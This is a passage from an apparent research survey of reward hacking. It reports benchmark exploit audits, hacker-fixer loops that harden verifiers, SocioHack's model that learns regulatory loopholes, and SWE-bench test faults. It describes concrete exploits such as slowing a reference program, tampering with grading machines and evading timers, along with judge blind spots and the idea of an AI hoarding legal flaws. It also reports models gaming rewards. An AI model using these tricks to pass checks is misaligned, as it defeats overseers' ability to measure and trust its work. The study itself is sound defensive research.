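Zhang's audit could still help a designer decide which tasks to repair first. Before training, Zhang took 16 solutions to each task from the model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts correlated strongly (0.80) with how much reward each task later gave such solutions. But the audit requires a better set of tests, and a designer who has one for every task could train on it instead.

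### Which faults can such tests find?

Ray's fuzzing finds only the kinds of fault already on a list. Ray chose the mistakes, built them into the verifiers and wrote the alterations that would expose them. In one experiment the fuzzer kept the alterations that worked and varied them further, and after one round every case it produced fooled the faulty verifier, but these cases were new versions of the same tricks. The approach is still worthwhile because designers repeat the same mistakes and checking for them takes little effort. However, a clean result means only that the listed faults are absent.

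The exact score in the access-control experiment can expose any error in a verifier, but only on explanations that someone thought to include. Without the padded explanations in the researchers' set, the sufficiency verifier would probably have looked much safer than it was. The audit also requires the true rules. When the researchers removed one important rule from a verifier's copy, the verifier misjudged 10.11% of all possible requests, and comparing it with its own outdated rules could not have revealed this.

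Zhang's method comes closest to finding unknown faults because a model writes the wrong programs, so designers don't have to imagine them first. The extra tests still have to catch each mistake, and samples taken before training show only what the model already does. Those samples were enough in Zhang's experiment because training hardly changed the errors, but a stronger model may discover new exploits during training. Designers can search again after each patch with a model as the attacker, though an attacker and a judge built from similar models may overlook the same faults.

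Some faults become visible only in a trained system. Nobody had listed hopping on one foot as a way for the humanoid robot to cheat at running, and the person who commented on it noticed it by watching. A designer using Eureka's simulations can train on a doubtful reward, look at the result and start again, because a whole search takes less than a day on eight graphics processors. A developer whose training runs take weeks has far fewer chances to do this and depends more on tests run beforehand.

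## Weaker models repairing verifiers against stronger attackers

A designer who wants to search for exploits again after every patch can have one model attack the verifier and another repair it. Two papers from overlapping teams automate this cycle. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, June 2026) presents a first version, and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) presents a more elaborate one. In both, a weaker model repairs the verifier and stronger models then attack it. Designers face the same situation whenever they prepare a verifier for a model that doesn't exist yet. The results are the most direct experimental support so far for Shah's and Leike's view that designers can use AI to keep up.

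### How many tasks have loopholes

Both papers draw on one audit of five public benchmarks in which an agent works at a computer's command line, for example to configure a server or repair a program. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass the verifiers without doing the tasks, and didn't show them the verifiers' code. Of the 4,848 attempts that passed, a model acting as judge classed 3,632 (75%) as exploits and the rest as honest solutions. People checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed exploit and agreed with the judge on all of them. This check didn't cover exploits that the judge had mistaken for honest solutions.

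The team has published three different counts of exploitable tasks, all with the same total of 3,632 exploits. The earliest count is in *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), the paper that released the data.

| Paper | Tasks audited | Exploitable tasks | Exploitable in Terminal Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues, April | 1,860 | 331 | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June | 1,968 | 323 | 13 of 89 |
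| Zeng and colleagues, October | 1,860 | 409 | 47 of 89 |

The numbers of audited tasks differ because the benchmarks share 108 tasks, which the figure of 1,968 counts twice. Zhong and colleagues removed duplicates from their 323 exploitable tasks but not from that total, so their reported share of 16% is slightly too low. Dividing 323 by the 1,860 distinct tasks gives 17%.

None of the papers explains the rise to 409, which is higher than the 395 candidates that Bercovich and colleagues had before they checked more closely and settled on 331. The count for SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks, is 238 in both June and October, so the whole increase comes from the other four benchmarks, where the count went from 85 to 171. Double counting can't explain it, because the count for Terminal Bench 2.0 alone more than tripled. The share of exploitable tasks in that widely used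 benchmark is either 15% or 53%, depending on the paper. A separate audit by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, but it also counted problems such as overly specific instructions, so it doesn't show which share is right.

Any of these counts could be too low, because an attacker sometimes does the task honestly despite its instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 1,027 of its 2,462 attempts, compared with 38 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

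Many tasks had several unrelated loopholes, so a designer gains little by blocking only the first exploit. One task asked the agent to set up a virtual display, and the models found three separate ways to fake one.

### Hacker, fixer and solver

Zhong and colleagues' *hacker-fixer loop* gives three roles to language models and repeats three steps:

1. The *hacker* tries to earn the full score without doing the task. It gets three attempts, and after a failure it can read a summary of what went wrong.
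2. The *fixer* reads a record of the successful attack and edits the verifier to block it.
3. The *solver* does the task honestly. If its solution passes, the patch stays. If not, the loop discards the patch and shows the fixer how the honest solution failed.

The hacker then attacks the repaired verifier. The loop ends after three failed attacks in a row or ten rounds of attack. Without the solver, the fixer could stop every exploit by writing a verifier that rejects everything.

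A weak hacker would miss exploits that a stronger attacker could find, so Zhong and colleagues gave it two advantages. One is access to the verifier's code. On a task that rewards speed relative to a reference program, a hacker with this access slowed the reference down instead of speeding up its own program, and the verifier reported a 93,862-fold improvement. None of the 49 attempts by a stronger model without access to the code used this exploit.

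The other advantage is a shared pool of patches. Tasks in the same benchmark often use the same grading code, so they share its loopholes. When a fixer writes a patch that isn't specific to its own task, it adds the patch to the pool, and fixers working on other tasks copy it.

### The June results

The loop worked best on KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write programs for graphics processors that must give correct results and run faster than a reference. Gemini 3 Flash was both hacker and fixer, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the repaired verifier without seeing its code. In some attacks, they received hints describing one of 15 exploits that other teams had published. The table shows the *attack success rate*, the share of deliberate exploit attempts that earned the score, for one task, which uses the same verifier as the other tasks.

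| Repairs | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with hints | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | Opus 4.7, no hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 76% | 61% |
| Hacker can't read the verifier, no pool | 52% | 20% | 61% |
| Pool only | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| Hacker reads the verifier, no pool | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With both of its advantages, the weaker model's repairs stopped every attack by Opus 4.7, but without them the repairs made no difference. Most of the repair to the verifier in the table came from the pool. The verifier's final version includes patches from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

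However, the loop's final verifier also rejected every honest solution. To save effort, the researchers had used the benchmark's reference program instead of a solver that writes its own solutions. The reference never calls a standard function for loading custom graphics code, although the task's instructions recommend it. The fixer blocked this function along with the exploits, and the reference still passed. In the eleventh round a fixer noticed and corrected the fault, but the next updates from the pool restored the faulty check.

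Zhong and colleagues then showed the fixer an honest solution that had failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. This raised the share of honest solutions accepted to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus, and the attacks still failed. The zeros in the table are from this corrected version. The same relaxation was unsafe when applied to the earlier verifier from the fifth round, where it raised Gemini's attack success rate without hints from 0% to 61%.

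The zeros also apply only to a fixed set of attacks. The researchers collected the attackers' programs once and scored them against every version of the verifier. They argue that an attacker with access to neither the verifier nor the result would submit the same programs each time. This is reasonable for a one-off test, but a model in training receives the result as its reward. The loop's hacker, which could read the code, was still finding new exploits when the experiment ended.

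Results on Terminal Bench were weaker. The loop repaired 77 tasks, which have much less in common with one another than KernelBench's do. Without hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 39.2% to 16.7%, or from 31.5% to 12.7% when attempts in which it simply did the task are excluded. With hints about eight exploits that people had discovered, its success rate fell only from 50% to 39%, and the most effective of the eight still worked in 73% of attempts.

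The repairs also made Terminal Bench reject some honest solutions. A model now acted as solver, but one successful solver shows only that some honest solution can still pass. Gemini's honest attempts passed 76.1% of the time before the repairs and 65.2% afterwards. On one task, debugging a statistical program, the fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation. This caught programs that faked a successful result, but it also rejected sound solutions that had changed the calculation, for instance by adding a standard correction against overfitting.

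In one version of the Terminal Bench experiment, where the fixers shared patches but the hacker couldn't read the verifier, attacks with hints succeeded more often after the repairs (50.7%) than before (42.9%). The hacker had never tried the kinds of exploits described in the hints, so the fixers hadn't defended against them. Zhong and colleagues think the patches also added code that those exploits could use.

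Patching the verifier can't close every loophole. One task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the data. From inside the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

### A separate place for grading

Many of the exploits that worked on Terminal Bench involve tampering with the machine on which the tests later run. In the October version, Zeng and colleagues therefore grade each task in a separate sandbox that the agent can't modify, much as the developer in the *Beam Model Technical Report* did. The system copies only listed files into this sandbox, and it creates the list by running the reference solution and recording which files change. The list is broad at first, and the fixer can shorten it, because each unnecessary file gives the agent another possible way to interfere with the tests.

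They also made it harder for a bad patch to get through. A patch has to pass three checks:

- A model reviews the patch and blocks it if it weakens the tests, hides them or changes what the task requires.
- The system reruns a collection of known honest solutions, all of which must still pass.
- A solver does the task from scratch, without seeing the verifier or the reference solution.

In one task, a patch passed with all 11 known solutions, but the solver wrote a new solution that needed a file missing from the list. The fixer put the file back and kept the rest of the patch.

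For Terminal Bench, the weaker model GPT-5.6 Luna repaired the verifiers, and its hacker could always read them. Three stronger models then attacked 102 repaired tasks, making three attempts per task under each condition. Claude Opus 5 was the most successful attacker. The table shows Opus 5's results from the original verifiers to the fifteenth and last round. Round 0 is the state after the move to separate sandboxes, before any patch.

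| State of the verifiers | Honest success | Attack, no hints | Attack, with hints | Attack, reading the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Round 0 | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Round 2 | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| Round 5 | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| Round 10 | 91.5% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% |
| Round 15 | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

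The success rate of an attacker without hints fell from 69.9% to 12.1%. The separate sandboxes, which closed a whole class of loopholes at once, account for more than two thirds of the fall. Hints about published exploits became a handicap, probably because they directed the attacker to loopholes that no longer existed.

The result is much less reassuring if the attacker can read the verifier. The sandboxes barely changed the attacker's success rate, which was still 63.1% after fifteen rounds. At least one of three attempts succeeded on 71.6% of the tasks.

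The honest success rate hardly changed, a clear improvement on the June paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro attacked Terminal Bench in both papers. Its attack success rate without hints fell by a similar proportion in each, about 60% in June and 65% in October, counting only exploits that a judge confirmed. But its honest success rate fell by 11 percentage points in June and by less than 2 in October. This comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ.

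### Diminishing returns

Against an attacker that reads the verifier, the first two rounds of patching lowered the success rate by almost 10 points per round. The drop per round was 1.3 points in rounds 3 to 5, 1.2 in rounds 6 to 10, and 0.8 in rounds 11 to 15. The total drop over rounds 11 to 15 was only 12 successes in 306 attempts, so the exact pace is uncertain, but the success rate fell at every measurement.

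If later rounds kept removing the same share of the remaining successes as rounds 11 to 15, it would take almost 60 more rounds to halve the 63.1%. Those rounds could be affordable, since model fees for the whole process came to about $1.45 per task, excluding some calls for judging and reviewing. The repair of SWE-bench Pro described earlier took about 50 minutes of an engineer's time per task, so this kind of automation could make closing loopholes far cheaper. Terminal Bench's maintainers have already adopted an earlier version of the loop to look for exploits.

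A bigger obstacle is that the hacker, a weaker model, can stop finding exploits while a stronger attacker still finds them. The loop normally stops working on a task after three failed attacks in a row, and more rounds can't close a loophole that the hacker never finds. On one KernelBench task, for example, the fixer made five successful repairs, and the hacker then found no more exploits. Opus 5 still found one, by doing the calculation on a part of the computer that the timer didn't measure.

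Across KernelBench, attackers that couldn't read the verifier again failed almost every time. Opus 5's success rate without hints fell from 93.1% to zero on 53 tasks, and the separate sandbox and an external timer accounted for nearly all of the drop. When Opus 5 could read the verifier, its success rate fell only from 98.1% to 81.1%. Zhong and colleagues had reported in June that repairs were completely successful on this benchmark, but they had not tested attackers that could read the repaired code.

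Repeating the search seems to help. Zeng and colleagues compared the loop with a single repair based on up to 15 successful attacks collected beforehand, using the same checks on patches. When Opus 5 could read the verifier, it succeeded in 83.3% of attempts against the single repair and 63.1% against the full loop. In a task on astronomy software, the hacker interfered with one part of the grading code after another, and each repair exposed the next weakness. The single repair missed one of these weaknesses, which Opus 5 exploited in all three attempts. All three attempts against the loop's version failed. However, the loop cost about six times as much per task, so some of its advantage may come from doing more work rather than from searching again after each patch.

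### Which parts of the loop matter

Zeng and colleagues also reran the Terminal Bench experiment with parts of the loop removed. These are the final results for Opus 5:

| Version | Honest success | Attack, no hints | Attack, reading the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Hacker can't read the verifier | 93.8% | 25.8% | 91.2% |
| Fixer can't change the list of files | 93.8% | 24.2% | 86.6% |
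| No separate sandbox | 91.2% | 33.3% | 92.8% |
| No rerun of known solutions | 87.6% | 9.5% | 65.7% |
| No fresh solution | 91.5% | 9.8% | 73.2% |
| No review of patches | 93.5% | 13.7% | 66.3% |
| None of these three checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

When the hacker used for patching couldn't read the verifier, fifteen rounds of patching achieved little against an attacker that could (91.2%, compared with 96.1% for the sandboxes alone). A weaker model can therefore prepare a verifier for attacks by a stronger one, but it needs at least as much information about the verifier as the attacker has. Designers can usually provide this because they have the code.

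Removing all three checks on patches produced the lowest attack rates in the table but reduced honest success to 71.2%. A designer who looked only at attack rates would choose this version and miss that drop. Most of the drop came in the first two rounds, which brought honest success down to 74.8%. In training, this verifier would deny reward to about one in five honest attempts that the original verifier would have rewarded.

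No single check explains the difference. Removing the rerun of known solutions lowered honest success by less than 4 points, and removing either of the other two checks didn't lower it at all, presumably because the remaining checks catch most of the same bad patches.

### Tasks the weaker model can't do

The 102 tasks are ones that Luna could both solve and exploit, so the figures don't describe Terminal Bench as a whole. The selection also leaves out tasks that Luna can't solve honestly, which are the ones where designers most need help. If Luna fails such a task after a patch, the designer can't tell whether the patch is too strict or the task is too hard. The designer could use known solutions instead, but in the June experiment on KernelBench, relying on a single reference solution badly misled the fixer.

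Every task in these experiments also has a result that a program can check and a description clear enough for a judge to tell an exploit from honest work. The thirty-year school plan has neither, and the fixer would have no successful plans to test its patches on.

Even for checkable tasks, the results depend on a judge. In October the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the three attackers. If Sol tends to classify its own exploits as honest work, its measured attack rates are too low. The results for Opus 5 avoid that problem, but Sol may also overlook some kinds of exploit whichever model uses them. Part of the measured fall in attack rates may not be real, because the loop removes the exploits that its own judge recognizes, and those left over may be harder for Sol to recognize too. This would not be a problem if Sol missed the same share of exploits before and after the repairs.

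Judges may also rely heavily on the attacker's written reasoning. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 look for exploits in the audit's records. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, it caught 82% of the exploits when it could read the attacker's reasoning and 44% when it saw only the actions and their results.

The gap between the weaker and stronger models is also modest. Luna and Sol are both versions of GPT-5.6, and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro are similarly closely related. The experiments therefore cover a gap of roughly one model generation at most. Rajan's comparison of Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 5.5 suggests that a larger gap could matter a lot, since the share of tasks with an exploit more than doubled while the tests stayed the same. A designer can respond by rerunning the loop whenever a better model becomes available, which is cheap enough to do often.

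### Attackers that learn from the reward

Neither team used the repaired tasks to train a model by reinforcement learning. SETA comes closest, since its tasks are meant for training. On 155 of them, the loop lowered Opus 5's attack success rate from 90.1% to 35.1% without hints, and from 98.9% to 74.2% when the model could read the verifier. The honest success rate fell from 95.3% to 90.3%.

Unlike these attackers, a model in training isn't told to cheat, so it may never look for the exploits that a determined attacker would find. It usually can't read the verifier either, so the lower attack rates seem more relevant. But it gets far more than three attempts, so it has many more chances to find a rare exploit, and it learns something about the tests from each reward.

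Zeng and colleagues propose, as future work, running the loop during training so that the verifiers improve along with the model. Zhong and colleagues give a reason to expect this to help. If the hacker and the model in training belong to the same generation, they will tend to think of the same exploits, and the hacker can find them first. The argument is weaker for exploits that neither would think of, because the model in training can still find them by accident.

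## Loopholes and patches in simulated regulations

The attackers in the verifier-hardening experiments never learned from the patched tasks. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Wei Liu and colleagues tested an attacker that does learn, using written regulations in place of verifiers. In their test environment, SocioHack, a language model earns points for doing well under a regulation. When the model succeeds through a loophole, another model writes a patch, and training continues under the amended rules.

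A regulation is much like a metric. It sets measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions, but these cover only part of what its writers want.

### How SocioHack works

SocioHack contains 72 environments of three kinds:

- 32 use real regulations as they stood before later amendments, on subjects such as drug patents, insider trading and airline tickets. The real amendments serve as an answer key.
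- 20 use invented but realistic regulations with planted loopholes, such as a threshold that firms can stay just below. GPT-5.1 wrote these from a human example, and people checked them.
- 20 move the same planted loopholes to places like a magical academy or an interstellar alliance, with the scoring unchanged. A model that relied on its memory of real institutions should do worse here.

The model receives some background, its role, the scoring rules and the current constraints. Its instructions are to get a high score, with no mention of loopholes. In the airline environment, for example, it plays a traveller who earns one point for each dollar saved and 50 points for arriving.

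Each round of training has five steps:

1. The model writes six strategies in ordinary prose.
2. A simulator reads each strategy, decides which actions from a fixed list it involves, and estimates the results using rules that the model can't see.
3. The simulator adds up the points, and the total is the reward.
4. If a strategy has succeeded through a loophole, a patch writer adds a constraint against it, which the model must obey from then on.
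5. Reinforcement learning updates the model.

The model being trained was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model. Gemini 3 Flash was both the simulator and the patch writer. The main experiment ran for ten rounds and produced 60 strategies per environment.

The airline rules have a well-known loophole called hidden-city ticketing. A flight from A to C with a change at B sometimes costs less than a flight from A to B, so a traveller going to B can buy the longer ticket and get off at B. A patch could require passengers to use every part of their ticket in order, and the model would then need to find another way to save money.

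### How many real loopholes the model found

After training, a judge model compared the strategies with the real amendments. An amendment counted as rediscovered if at least one strategy exploited the loophole that the amendment had closed. The rediscovery rate was 61.25%, and precision, the share of strategies that matched a real amendment, was 90.85%.

Liu and colleagues compared this with three methods that leave the model unchanged. One samples 60 strategies, another shows the model the growing list of patches, and the third is an evolutionary search that combines and alters the best strategies so far. The table gives the share of known loopholes that each method found.

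| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes, realistic setting | Planted loopholes, fictional setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Prompting with patches | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Training helped the model find loopholes in real regulations, but sampling from the untrained model already found 88% as many, so most of the ability was present before any reward hacking. With planted loopholes, training was no better than evolutionary search, and in the fictional setting it was worse than sampling. Liu and colleagues think this is because each of those environments has only one main weakness, which leaves little to discover once the model has found it. A real regulation has several that a model can find one after another.

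The prompting result suggests that patches restrain a model that can't learn. On real regulations, the model that saw the patches found fewer loopholes than the one that was only sampled. A model trained under the same kind of pressure found more, which supports the researchers' view that updating the model keeps it searching new areas.

Memorization could explain some of the success with real regulations, since people have written about these loopholes for years and the model's training data probably includes some of that writing. No method did worse in the fictional environments than in the matching realistic ones, which is some evidence against this. But the fictional environments disguise only the planted loopholes, not those in real regulations, so we can't tell how many of the real ones the model worked out and how many it had memorized.

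The scoring also favours broad strategies. One airline strategy matched nine of the ten real amendments. It combined hidden-city tickets with advice to carry only hand luggage, since checked bags go to the final destination, and to keep frequent-flyer accounts separate from unusual bookings. The last tip helps travellers avoid detection rather than comply with the rules.

### Penalties and other restraints

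A regulator might respond to repeated exploits by raising the penalties. In SocioHack's social media environment, the penalty is 10 points for a removed post and 100 for a suspended account. The researchers multiplied the penalties in all 32 real regulations by factors from 0 to 20. Higher penalties delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. This may be because, as the airline strategy illustrates, a penalty matters only if the rules identify a violation, so raising it also increases the reward for strategies that avoid being identified.

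Another experiment tested restraints on the training itself, using three regulations on insider trading, tax and bankruptcy. Without restraints, the model rediscovered 70% of the amendments. Making its choice of words less random reduced the variety of strategies it tried and lowered this to 57%, the lowest rate under any restraint. With only three regulations, some of that difference could be due to chance.

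Penalizing the trained model for straying from the original model, the standard precaution against reward hacking, left the figure between 67% and 73%. The penalty didn't help much because the original model was already proposing many of the loopholes.

### A hundred rounds of patching

Ten rounds may not give patches enough time to work. Liu and colleagues therefore extended training to 100 rounds in five environments.

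| Regulation | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score | Real amendments rediscovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

Scores mostly peaked early, then levelled off or declined, while the number of loopholes kept growing through all 100 rounds. Later strategies often reused an earlier mechanism but described it in language that looked more compliant.

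This makes the count of loopholes hard to interpret. If a reworded strategy counts as a new loophole, the 64 loopholes in the drug-patent rules represent fewer than 64 different ideas. Much of the growth could come from the same few mechanisms reappearing because no patch had closed them.

The patches also achieved more than the count suggests. In the last round, no attempts passed in four of the five environments, and one in six (17%) passed in the airline environment. One round is not enough to show that the search had finished. But a regulator would care about how much people gain from loopholes as well as how many exist, and by the end the gains were below their peak in most of these environments.

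### Why the patches fail: the drug-patent rules

The drug-patent environment is based on the Hatch–Waxman Act, the US law that governs how generic drugs reach the market. If the maker of a brand-name drug sues a generic manufacturer over a patent, the regulator must delay approving the generic, usually for up to 30 months. Brand-name companies used to be able to get several of these delays in a row.

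The patches that came out of training followed roughly the order of the real reforms:

| What the patches restricted | What happened in reality |
|---|---|
| Repeated 30-month delays | Congress limited companies to one per generic application in 2003 |
| Settlements that pay a generic manufacturer to wait | The Supreme Court opened these to antitrust challenge in 2013 |
| Repeated lawsuits, and exclusivity extended through minor changes to a drug | Bills in Congress would restrict some of these practices, but none had passed by 2026 |

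All these practices give a brand-name company more time without a competitor. A patch that limits 30-month delays removes one way of gaining time, but an extra month without a competitor is worth as much as before, so the model can still earn points by finding another way to delay the generic.

Patches fail even more easily when they describe only the form an exploit has taken so far. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a patch forbids paying a generic manufacturer to delay its launch. The brand-name company could instead buy marketing services from that manufacturer at three times the usual price. The contract would no longer mention a delay, but patients would wait just as long for the cheaper drug. Liu and colleagues report the same pattern in the drug-patent and credit-card environments, where strategies adapted to the wording of patches but kept the same underlying structure.

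They conclude that exploitation continues unless a patch repairs the reward function itself. A designer can do that in a simulation by changing what earns points. Legislators have less control, since the profit from a month without competition comes from the market. They can tax that profit or award it to someone else, but a rule about contracts won't eliminate it.

The historical order is less impressive than it looks, because three steps would fall into the right order by chance one time in six. The researchers present this environment as a case study, call the ordering a tendency, and note that the search is guided by rewards rather than dates. The orders could also match because legislators may deal first with the practices that cost the public most, while a model that maximizes points would tend to find the most profitable practices first. Either the model in training or the patch writer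 may also have remembered the history. Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote the patches, may have known what Congress did in 2003.

### Loopholes the model doesn't recognize

If patches can't keep up, a designer might ask the model to report its own exploits. When Liu and colleagues asked the model whether the strategies it had found were exploitative, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes on average, with large differences between subjects. It was fairly reliable when a strategy used openly legal or ethical language, but it tended to miss loopholes that depended on an unclear procedure or on how two institutions' rules interact.

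Refusals, like the other safeguard and the weaker patches, respond mainly to how a strategy is worded. The model often refused when the researchers told it to hack the system and find a loophole. It almost never refused when they asked for a high score, although the resulting strategies also exploited loopholes. It also refused more often in the realistic settings than in the fictional ones, even though the planted loopholes were identical.

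### How much the simulation can tell us

These experiments used a model in place of a real institution. It read and interpreted each strategy and awarded the points, so the model being trained may have learned to exploit the simulator instead of the regulation. The researchers looked for signs of this in two ways.

Human annotators reviewed 64 strategies and judged the simulator's interpretations reasonable 89.8% of the time. When the simulator had recorded at least one action, however, both annotators approved of only 73.9% of its interpretations.

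The researchers also asked the model which of two strategies the simulator would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and they take this as evidence that it wasn't simply exploiting the simulator's preferences. This evidence is weak because reinforcement learning can strengthen an exploit that the model can't explain or predict. For example, a model could learn to write in a style that the simulator overrates without being able to pick out that style in a comparison.

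The judge that matched strategies to amendments did better, agreeing with human labels on 93 of 100 pairs. Some of its errors inflate the results. In one case, it matched a strategy of removing pre-ticked consent boxes to an amendment that bans such boxes, although the strategy only complied with the amendment. In other cases, it missed real matches. An amendment counts as rediscovered if just one of many strategies matches it, so even occasional false matches could noticeably raise the number of rediscovered amendments.

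Four other models, trained in the same way, rediscovered between 46% and 52% of the amendments, so the behaviour isn't limited to one model. All the trained models were open and of moderate size. A stronger model would probably find more loopholes, and a stronger patch writer might write better patches, but nobody has tested what happens when both improve.

The lack of human review matters most for the claim that patching fails. Nobody with legal training read the patches before they took effect, and a good lawyer would have noticed that some of them banned a phrase instead of a practice. On the other hand, SocioHack's patches arrive in the next round, while real drug companies had 19 years between the original law and the 2003 amendment.

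### Why verifier patches worked better

The patch writer's ability can't explain the difference from the KernelBench results, because Zhong and colleagues also used Gemini 3 Flash to write the patches in their hacker-fixer loop. Their patches were code that ran on every submission, so an attacker couldn't get past one by describing the same exploit differently. A SocioHack patch is a sentence, and a model has to interpret the strategies written under it. Zeng and colleagues also moved grading out of the agent's reach, while most of SocioHack's patches left the source of the reward in place. Their attackers were fixed models, whereas SocioHack's learned from every round. Part of the contrast also comes from comparing a running total of loopholes, which can never fall, with an attack success rate, which can. SocioHack's pass rates in the last round look much more like the results of the verifier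 experiments. No experiment has varied these factors separately. I'd guess that the form of the patch matters most, since even a fixed attacker can reword its strategy.

### Testing a rule before it takes effect

The same results look much better to a regulator. The real amendments often came only after people had exploited the loopholes, whereas the model found over half of those loopholes in a simulation. Liu and colleagues suggest running this search on a draft regulation so that its writers can close loopholes before anyone profits from them. They describe the output as hypotheses that legal experts must check.

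A regulator would face difficulties that the experiment avoided. A new rule has no answer key, so experts would have to judge every proposed loophole without knowing which ones matter. Somebody would also have to write the simulator's list of actions and their consequences before knowing how people will exploit the rule. An action missing from the list can't earn points, even if it would be profitable in reality. Each patch would also need something like the hacker-fixer loop's solver to check that it still allows honest conduct. A company that had never exploited anything might reasonably object to obeying 58 extra rules about drug patents.

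A search that finds no loopholes would be poor evidence that a rule is sound. The 100-round run on the basketball salary cap rediscovered only 30% of the known amendments.

The essay *can we rely on law*, a response to the study, is nevertheless optimistic, provided that governments prepare. They can draft a rule in private, spend months testing it for loopholes with the best models available before the public sees it, and decide when it takes effect. They can also limit what people are allowed to do without a licence, which leaves less room for creative compliance.

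This advantage may not last long. The essay describes a hypothetical bill drafted with a leading model in 2027. When it comes into force three months later, newer models find loopholes that the drafters' model missed. Companies also adopt new tools faster than governments do and know more about their own plans. *Legal Zero-Days* (2025) raises the concern that an advanced AI system could collect flaws in the law and use them later to get around safeguards, in which case finding a loophole wouldn't lead to a patch.

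Lawmakers can write a broad standard and let a judge apply it afterwards, instead of making rules ever more precise. According to the essay, when US export controls covered any company at least 50% owned by a sanctioned firm, companies responded with shells that were 49.9% owned, and officials then began treating significant minority ownership as a warning sign. That test is harder to evade because it has no exact threshold, but it is also harder for honest companies to follow, since they can't be sure in advance what counts as significant.

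The drug-patent case contains a standard of this kind. No federal statute bans payments for delay outright, but the 2013 decision allowed courts to examine them under general antitrust law. A court can ask what the marketing contract was really for. SocioHack didn't test standards like this, so its results are more informative about patching with specific rules than about law in general. But courts are slow, and according to the essay, standards work best when unusual cases are rare. If AI lets thousands of companies each produce a plausible workaround, judges would have to consider every one on its merits, and the companies could keep using them in the meantime.

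## The repair record of public AI benchmarks

Nobody assigns attackers and defenders to a public benchmark, so its history shows how designers cope outside an experiment. Auditors have found three kinds of fault in these tests:

- A test rejects correct work, which makes the score too low.
- The model has seen the answers in training, which makes the score too high.
- The model uses an exploit during the test, which also makes the score too high.

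Only the exploit is reward hacking, but all three faults show how well designers look after a metric.

### SWE-bench Verified

Many tests in the first version of SWE-bench, published in 2023, failed correct solutions. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the benchmark, and in August 2024 it published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon treated this as the standard measure of coding ability. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause.

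OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that followed, which covered 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests required details that were missing from the task description. One set of tests, for example, imports a function by a name that doesn't appear in the description, so an equivalent function with another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. In one case, the original fix had addressed three issues, but the task described only one of them.

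The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, about one in six of the full 500. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6%, so the best models were much closer to the ceiling than they appeared.

A model could pass such tests if it had memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These problems account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over those six months. On one of them, the model's reasoning included an unstated parameter that the tests required and the software version that introduced it.

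To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed. Because GPT-5 had been given the solution, another judge checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed it. All three models could reproduce the fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

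OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, 18 months after publishing it, without trying to repair it. The audit of the tests covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was likely to miss tests that were too lenient, because models usually pass those. Rajan found exploitable tasks in the benchmark by attacking it.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. It had checked the new benchmark for leaked answers and found few, but apparently hadn't audited the tests in the same way. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced the same switch for a public dashboard that tracks AI progress.

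The day after OpenAI's recommendation, an outside critic who had reviewed 100 random tasks with Claude's help called Pro much worse than its predecessor. In one task, the tests required a wrong result because they came from a version of the program with a bug that was later fixed.

OpenAI needed more than four months to reach a similar conclusion. By then the best score on the 731 public tasks had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the audit, published in July 2026. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways:

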